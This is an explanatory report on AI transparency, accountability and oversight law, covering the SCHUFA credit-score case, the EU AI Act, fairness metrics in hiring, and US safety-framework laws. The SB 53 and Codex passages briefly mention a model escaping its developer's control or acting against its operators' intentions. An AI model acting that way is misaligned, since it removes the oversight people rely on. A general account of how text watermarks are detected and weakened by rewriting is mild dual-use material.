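# Transparency, Accountability and Human Oversight Requirements for AI Systems

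## What transparency, accountability and human oversight mean in AI law

Transparency, accountability and human oversight are requirements that governments place on the organisations that build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Transparency means giving a particular audience the information it needs about an AI system for its own task. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. The most detailed legal versions are European. The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains rules of all three kinds, and EU data protection law contained some of them years earlier.

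A German credit dispute shows how transparency, accountability and human oversight apply together in practice. In July 2018 a woman applied for a 5,000-euro loan from EasyCredit, a service of the bank TeamBank. The bank obtained her score from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, which uses data about people to estimate how likely they are to repay. Her score was 85.96%. TeamBank classed that as "significantly increased to high risk" and rejected her application, although SCHUFA had no negative payment entries on file for her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

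She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. According to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation and how they were weighted. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. Her case raises the questions of what anyone had to tell her, who could have stopped the loan refusal, and who is accountable if it was wrong.

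Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seemed to fit the case. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Because the rule depends on automation, it does not matter whether SCHUFA's statistics count as AI. But it did matter who had made the decision. If the bank alone had made it, SCHUFA owed her no special explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score was produced. The CJEU closed that gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score leads banks to refuse in almost all cases.

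In November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled that SCHUFA had to explain her own score to her, and that the state data protection commissioner had to enforce this. The court allowed appeals, PPC Land reported.

The person best placed to stop the refusal was a TeamBank employee with the file open and the authority to depart from the score. TeamBank argued that it also weighed factors such as income and existing debts. Perhaps it did, but if poor scores nearly always end in refusal, its employees must rarely depart from them.

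### Transparency to whom

Transparency has to be defined for a particular audience, because different audiences need different information. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the amended text is fairly explicit about this. Article 11 requires technical documentation that regulators can use to assess whether the system complies. Article 13 requires instructions for the organisation using the system, covering, among other things, how accurate the system is, what could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs on particular groups of people.

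The employee who oversees the system needs to know what a given output means and when to distrust it. A rejected applicant needs to know what counted against her, which is a matter for data protection law. The public mostly needs to know that AI is being used at all, so Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot and that deepfakes be labelled.

Information that is useful to one audience can be useless to another. A regulator could use SCHUFA's full formula to test the scores for errors or bias, but most applicants could do little with it. The Wiesbaden court took roughly this view, letting SCHUFA keep its formula secret from the applicant as long as it explained which of her data had led to the result. Trade secrecy is also a weaker objection to disclosure when the information goes to an authority that can keep it confidential. Article 13 has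 "transparency" in its title but gives the applicant no information, because the instructions it requires go to the system's user.

### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" is the loosest of the three terms. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European governance, Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition with identifiable parts. An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

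Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of a sanction. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens thinks a sanction must be possible, even if it is not imposed, because otherwise an actor merely hands over information. He prefers the word "consequences" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still get people redress, and because the consequences may come from someone other than the forum. He does not count publication alone as accountability, since it may give a forum material to work with but does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise the actor.

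Bovens was writing about public officials, but his scheme fits companies well enough and shows where the SCHUFA case stalled. The applicant's first forum was the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, to whom she complained in October 2018. In June 2020 the commissioner accepted SCHUFA's general account and declined to act. The applicant then sued the state, so the regulator had to justify its own conduct in court. The court left the choice of measures against SCHUFA to the commissioner. Every element of Bovens's definition was present in some form from the start, but she still waited seven years because the first forum judged the account sufficient.

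A Hamburg case involved the same elements but had a different result. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the city's data protection commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, and the company did not adequately explain the rejections when the customers asked for reasons. The commissioner had reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted it.

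The GDPR uses "accountability" more narrowly than Bovens does. Under Article 5(2), the organisation in charge of the data must comply with the Regulation's principles and "be able to demonstrate" that it does. This provision covers only the account, while other articles provide the forum and the consequences.

### Oversight before and after the decision

Accountability in this sense applies after the fact. The prospect of being held to account may make a company more careful, but someone still has to catch individual errors in time, which is the purpose of human oversight. Lawyers and engineers distinguish two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must act before an output takes effect, as when a loan officer signs each refusal. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

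The GDPR and the AI Act provide for human involvement at different points. When the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. This remedy applies to one person's case, usually after an unfavourable decision. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires the makers of certain systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively throughout their use, whether or not anyone complains.

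The older rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that includes an employee in the procedure can argue that the article no longer applies. Whether the article applies then depends on how much the employee contributes to the decision. The SCHUFA judgment limited this argument, at least for scores that lenders nearly always follow.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

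The AI Act attaches its duties to roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for example a bank that uses a credit-scoring tool. The affected person is someone about whom a decision is made with the help of the system. (The GDPR, written for data and not for AI, calls that person the data subject, and the organisation that decides why and how to process the data the controller.)

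The same organisation can be both provider and deployer, because the Act's definitions allow an organisation to put a system into service for its own use. A bureau that builds a scoring model, runs it and sells only the scores would seem to be both. It is debatable whether a bank that buys a score also "uses" the system, and SCHUFA and its critics had much the same argument under the GDPR.

The strictness of the duties depends mainly on what the system does. High-risk systems face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement or credit assessment. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include those for medical devices, toys and lifts.

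A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Its provider has separate duties regardless of how the model is eventually used. Using such a model lengthens the supply chain. One company may train the model, a second may turn it into a lending tool, and a bank may use the tool on customers who have not heard of either company.

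### How the requirements entered law

The oldest of these requirements is the limit on automated decisions. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone about matters such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, replaced the directive in May 2018 and carried the right over into Article 22. The CJEU had no opportunity to interpret the article until the SCHUFA case, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted.

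Principles written for AI came later. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI. It calls for transparency and explainability, for those who build and operate AI to be accountable for its proper functioning, and for safeguards such as a capacity for human determination. The AI Act turned similar ideas into enforceable duties five years later.

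There is also an international treaty on AI, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with a wider membership, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe explained that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its own member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The treaty therefore cannot enter into force before February 2027.

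Even then, its reach over companies will vary, because the convention lets each party choose how to deal with private actors. Norway has committed to applying the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will meet the obligation through the AI Act, so the convention adds little to what companies in the EU must already do.

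### When the AI Act applies

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages, and the EU has since moved several of the dates. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Cooley (2026), another law firm, explained that the delay was mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

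| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 duties, including disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) for systems on the market before 2 August 2026; bans on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
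| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose AI models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment left most of the transparency timetable unchanged, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading it as a general pause. But the delay matters a good deal to someone in the SCHUFA applicant's position. Credit assessment falls under Annex III, so the duty to design scoring systems for human oversight starts only in December 2027, and until then she depends on the GDPR.

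She may depend on it for longer than that. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The 2030 deadline for public authorities does not apply to a private lender's tool, so a bank could in principle keep using an old scoring model for years without the Act's high-risk rules ever applying to it.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

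Neither country has a general AI statute like the EU's. In the United States, existing laws apply sector by sector, and some states have added their own AI laws. For example, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons, whether or not a computer made the decision.

The UK also relies on existing law, chiefly data protection, equality and sector rules. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called this legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators each deal with some AI harms but nobody coordinates them, so people who are harmed may find no route to redress. The committee also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to spot the risks. These are judgements based on more than 70 written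 submissions and ten hearings, not measurements of how often the law fails.

Part of the problem is timing. In the accompanying announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee wrote that UK law mostly takes effect when somebody deploys a system, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and the institute has no statutory powers. In Bovens's terms, the actor has no obligation and the forum can impose no consequences. The committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator able to punish wrongdoing. It added that merely having a human in the loop should not count as meaningful human involvement.

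## How a stated commitment becomes a duty that can be checked

A company's promise that its hiring software does not discriminate becomes checkable in steps. Legislators make non-discrimination a legal requirement, and standards bodies describe technical ways to meet it. The company sets up internal controls that produce evidence. An authority can demand that evidence and penalise a breach. At some point, someone must also decide how much unequal treatment is too much, and EU law leaves that decision open for longer than one might expect.

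### No discrimination in hiring

EU equality directives forbid employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, whether or not they use software. The ban also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it.

The AI Act adds duties for the software's provider because Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act. These duties start in December 2027 for hiring tools.

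Neither article names a metric or a threshold. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises this gap and warns that AI systems might perpetuate existing biases as a result. It lists several fairness measures that a regulator could adopt, but these measures can give opposite results for the same tool.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software shortlists 200 of the men and 140 of the women. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, because it selected 20% of the men and 14% of the women. Now suppose that 400 of the men and 280 of the women were qualified, and that the software shortlisted only qualified people. It passes equal opportunity, which requires that qualified applicants have the same chance in each group, because it selected half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women. It also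 passes equalised odds, which in its usual form also requires equal selection rates for unqualified applicants, because it selected none from either group.

The result of an equal opportunity test depends heavily on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the labels come from past recruiters who underrated women, the test will miss the bias it is meant to detect.

The best-known threshold for selection rates is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is 70% of the men's, so the tool would fail. EU law has no equivalent figure. The AI Act lets the provider choose both the metric and the threshold, as long as they are "appropriate to the intended purpose".

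### The risk management system

Article 9 makes this choice part of a risk management system, which the provider must maintain throughout the AI system's life. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It then estimates how likely and severe they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. After release, it adds what it learns from monitoring. It must try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then control what it cannot remove, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

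In the hiring example, the risk is that the software screens out women at a higher rate than men. If this happens because the model marks applicants down for career breaks, the provider could remove that feature. It could also add an alert for when the gap in selection rates widens, and tell employers which kinds of CV the software reads poorly.

Article 9 requires that the risk remaining at the end of the process "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. In practice, the provider judges first and an authority may disagree later. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if an employer advertises a job only where men are likely to see it, the software provider has no duty under Article 9 to correct this.

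### Controls, tests and evidence

Somebody then has to check that all this happened. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into 66 verification methods under eleven headings. The paper separates controls, which check procedures, safeguards and documents, from tests of how a system behaves. It also records whether each method concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

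Only 13 of the 66 methods are tests. Every method listed for human oversight is a control, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. For fairness, the assessor has two tests, which are to check whether anyone examined the data for under-represented groups and to verify that the provider applied fairness metrics across protected groups. A provider could satisfy the literal wording of the second test by measuring a large gap and doing nothing to reduce it.

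Buscemi and colleagues offer the mapping as a reusable reference, not a complete rulebook. They applied it to software for detecting cyberattacks inside vehicles, which the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing. This is some evidence that the mapping can organise the assessment of a real system. But detecting intrusions in a truck's network does not require choosing between definitions of fairness, so the case does not test the mapping on that kind of choice.

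*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. As evidence, a provider might compare scores statistically across demographic groups, run simulated applicants through the system, or remove one item from a CV to see how the score changes. It might also set an automatic alert for when a measure such as demographic parity passes a safety limit, though it would have to pick the limit itself. The toolkit has not yet been evaluated empirically.

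The provider may be unable to get some of the evidence, because many hiring tools run on another company's large language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's developer owes its business customers only part of the documentation it must prepare for the EU's AI Office. The provider of the hiring tool is still legally responsible for showing that the tool complies. The Act requires the two companies to settle the necessary access in a written agreement, but a small software firm is poorly placed to negotiate one with a leading AI developer.

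An inspector could use the technical file to establish a breach of the AI Act in several ways. The file might contain no comparison between groups, or a threshold that the provider set only after seeing the results. It might show that the provider released the tool even though it missed the provider's own threshold. The maximum fine for a large company is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

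A discrimination claim depends on other evidence. Selection rates of 20% for one group and 14% for another might lead a court to presume indirect discrimination, and the employer would then have to justify the practice. The employer could therefore lose in court even if the provider's documentation were faultless.

### Which systems the provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. Hiring tools fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For these systems, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which no outsider takes part. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

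Biometric systems, in point 1, are the exception. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where these are lacking, specifications issued by the European Commission. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law.

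A harmonised standard is a technical document that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following the standard is optional, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show in another way that its system meets those requirements.

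The first such standard for the AI Act arrived late. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations writing the standards, originally had until April 2025, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. They adopted EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists the risk management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness standard as under development.

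EN 18286 probably does not set a numerical limit on unequal shortlisting in hiring. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a management system, and says it is not specific to any sector.

### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

The provider cannot know everything about how a customer will use its system, so Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The deployer must describe where in its work it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups the system is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body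 that enforces the Act.

The duty to assess a system's effect on people's rights covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit assessment or for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so a supermarket chain that shortlists applicants with software need not make the assessment, though a city council using the same software must.

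Even where the duty applies, Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system. It requires a record that an authority can examine, but any limit on risk must come from other law.

### From voluntary safety framework to state law

AI developers wrote their own safety rules before any legislature did. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classes a model as "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing such a model. An internal group reviews the test results and safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

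The steps are the same as in hiring. OpenAI sets both the metric, which is how well the model performs in hacking tests, and the threshold, which is a description in words that staff must interpret. Evidence of a breach would be a record, perhaps in the model's system card, showing that a model rated High was released without the promised safeguards. While the framework was voluntary, the only penalty for a breach was damage to the company's reputation.

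California made safety commitments a legal duty for some AI developers with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, through causes such as helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. The framework must explain how the company sets its risk thresholds, applies safeguards and protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law separately requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers.

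New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring the two closer together by amending New York's. After the 2026 amendments, the two laws compare as follows.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with framework duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds |
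| Core duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. According to the group, OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its operators' intentions, and OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only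 for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Before SB 53 this would have been an argument about the company's good faith, but it is now a legal question, though only the attorney general can bring the case.

The EU has a similar arrangement for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have binding duties to manage severe risks and can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a company has named someone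 responsible for a risk, but it is much harder to check whether the company set its risk threshold sensibly.

Both state laws face federal pressure. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The White House sent Congress recommendations for such a law in March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

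### Who decides how much is too much

Critics object that these arrangements leave political decisions to unelected bodies. The legislature has left engineers, standards committees and the companies themselves to make value judgements about how much unequal treatment a hiring tool may produce and how much catastrophic risk a company may run.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the AI standards and that the public cannot find out whom the experts work for. In its reply, the European Commission acknowledged that the responsible department held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It described standardisation as private and "market driven", and said it could not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard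 met the law's objectives.

In its defence, the Commission said it controls the process at both ends. It writes the request, follows the drafting through seven officials who attend without a vote, and reviews each standard before citing it. About a dozen officials examined all the drafts in February 2025. Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it. Article 41 also lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards neglect fundamental rights, but only if it has not cited a standard on the requirement and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

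These powers work best against a standard that plainly contradicts the Act. They are much less useful against one that leaves the fairness threshold to each provider, because the Act does the same. The rush to finish the standards has made matters worse. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on drafts that pass their consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from that stage will then wait for the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

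A better reply for hiring is that the provider's threshold is not final. Courts still apply discrimination law, and a presumption of conformity with the AI Act does not bind them on whether an employer discriminated. A single statutory threshold would also impose one definition of fairness on every kind of job. It seems reasonable to let providers choose the threshold if they choose it in advance and write down their reasons, and if someone outside the company reads those reasons. The last condition may not be met, because hiring tools need no outside assessment before sale and rejected applicants rarely see anyone else's results.

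For safety frameworks, the objection is stronger. Neither SB 53 nor any older body of law defines how much help with a cyberattack is too much. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but SB 53 gives it no power to reject a framework for being too lax. A company that finds its threshold inconvenient can raise it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Defenders of the law can fairly answer that nobody yet knows how to write a good numerical limit, and that a company that weakens its promises must now at least do so publicly. But strict promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

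## What developers must disclose about their systems

A safety framework describes what a developer intends to do, but people also need facts about a particular system to judge whether it is safe or fair. The AI Act requires developers to provide different documents to different readers.

| Reader | Document | Rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Article 11 and Annex IV |
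| Deployers | Instructions for using a high-risk system | Article 13 |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Documentation of a general-purpose model | Article 53(1)(a) |
| Companies building on a general-purpose model | A shorter set of documentation | Article 53(1)(b) |
| The public | Summary of the model's training data | Article 53(1)(d) |
| The public | Chatbot notices, marks and labels on AI content | Article 50 |

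### Technical documentation for regulators

The provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. For a credit-scoring tool, the provider must describe the tool's general logic, what it optimises, and the assumptions its designers made about the people it will score. The provider must also record where the training data came from and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned it. The file must include the metrics used to measure accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

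The signature gives an inspector a named person to question about a number in the file. Providers keep the file for ten years but hand it over only when an authority makes a reasoned request.

### Instructions for deployers

The instructions under Article 13 must state the level of accuracy a deployer can expect and the metric used to measure it. The choice of metric matters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default. A tool that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate, but it identifies none of the defaulters. A bank would learn more from the share of defaulters the tool catches and the number of people it flags who would have repaid. Article 13 does not require the provider to choose the most informative metric.

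The provider must also describe known limits, such as lower accuracy for applicants with short credit histories, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. The instructions must set out the human oversight measures, including any features that help staff interpret an output. Deployers must follow the instructions, which gives providers some reason to fill them with warnings. A warning such as "Always verify the result" protects the provider but doesn't help a loan officer identify which results to doubt.

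### Documentation for companies that build on a model

Article 53 requires two sets of documentation for general-purpose models. The AI Office and national authorities can request the first, which covers the model's architecture, size, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Companies that build products on the model get the second, which covers its abilities and limits, its licence, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. These companies have no right to the figures on computing power or energy use. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both sets unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

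The transparency chapter of the general-purpose AI Code of Practice combines these lists into a single Model Documentation Form, which shows who is entitled to each item. Companies that sign the chapter agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years, and normally to answer a business customer's request for further information within 14 days. According to Euronews (2025), 26 companies signed the Code early on, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI must still meet the duties in Article 53, but they have to show that they do so in some other way.

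### Training-data summaries and system cards for the public

Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. For material collected from the web, larger companies must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper can probably learn from this list whether the developer used its site, but a novelist usually cannot learn whether the developer used her book, because the template does not require a list of individual works.

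Most of what the public knows about a model's risks comes from its system card, the report on abilities, tests, risks and safeguards that a developer usually publishes at release. System cards began as voluntary, and the AI Act contains no general duty to publish one, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers therefore still decide most of what goes in. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies publish long technical reports that leave out the model's size and architecture.

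### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 covers people who may never read any documentation. Its first paragraph requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction starts, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A customer service employee who drafts replies with AI does not have to mention it, as long as the employee properly reviews and sends them.

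The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or negotiating a contract. An agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot predict when its agent will meet a human, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever that is reasonably likely. Article 50 does not mention disclosing whom an agent acts for, and the guidelines are not binding, so a provider could contest that requirement in court.

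### Marking content so that software can detect it

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make available a way to detect the marks. The European Commission treats the two requirements as inseparable, so a mark that only the provider can detect does not comply. The duty covers AI-written summaries but not source code, grammar correction or translation.

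A separate Code of Practice, on AI-generated content, describes how to comply. PPC Land reported that its signatories must use at least two layers of marking for most content that circulates online. One is metadata, a signed and time-stamped record attached to the file, which can hold precise information but is lost in a screenshot. The other is an imperceptible watermark, which survives more kinds of copying because it is part of the content itself.

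Text is the hardest kind of output to watermark. In one well-known method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model is made to favour one half. In ordinary writing, about 50% of words fall in the favoured half. If 140 words of a 200-word text do, that is more than five standard deviations above the expected 100, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. At the same 70% rate, a 20-word text has 14 favoured words, which ordinary writing would reach about one time in 17. A detector therefore needs a fairly long passage, and rewriting the passage weakens the signal.

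The law requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable only as far as this is technically feasible. Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories promise to make their marks non-removable "to the best of their abilities". Interoperability means that tools that work across companies should be able to detect one company's marks. Massin (2026) reports in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has partnered with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others on its SynthID watermark.

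The content Code has broad industry support, with 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). But the people most likely to deceive others can download an open model and run it without the watermark. Article 50 covers complete systems released under open-source licences but not models released on their own, though the Commission encourages developers of those models to add marking. A mark is therefore good evidence that an AI produced an image, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a photograph is real.

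### Labelling deepfakes, and the exception for reviewed text

Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly or audibly, because machine-readable marks do not help someone scrolling through a news feed. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a more discreet disclosure. The duty does not apply to individuals acting in a personal capacity, even when they post a deepfake on social media, or to platforms that only distribute other people's content. However, the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

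Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a summary of a town council's decision. They can leave the label off if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, so a spelling check is not enough. The exception lapses if an AI rewrites the text after approval. The identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find.

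The exception replaces transparency with accountability. Readers are not told that an AI wrote the article, but they know who is responsible if it is wrong. This seems reasonable for a newspaper with an editor and a reputation to protect. It is harder to defend for an unknown website, because readers cannot tell whether somebody checked the article or the publisher just omitted the label. To find out, an authority would have to ask for proof of the review.

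### How much developers disclose

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its flagship model, the model itself, and how the model is used after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

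The 13 companies' final scores averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much computing power the final training run took. All 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

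The average was 58 in 2024, and some of the decline since then is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and half as many companies submitted reports. However, Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and assessed a different group of companies. The lower average therefore does not fully support the conclusion in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that AI companies had become less transparent.

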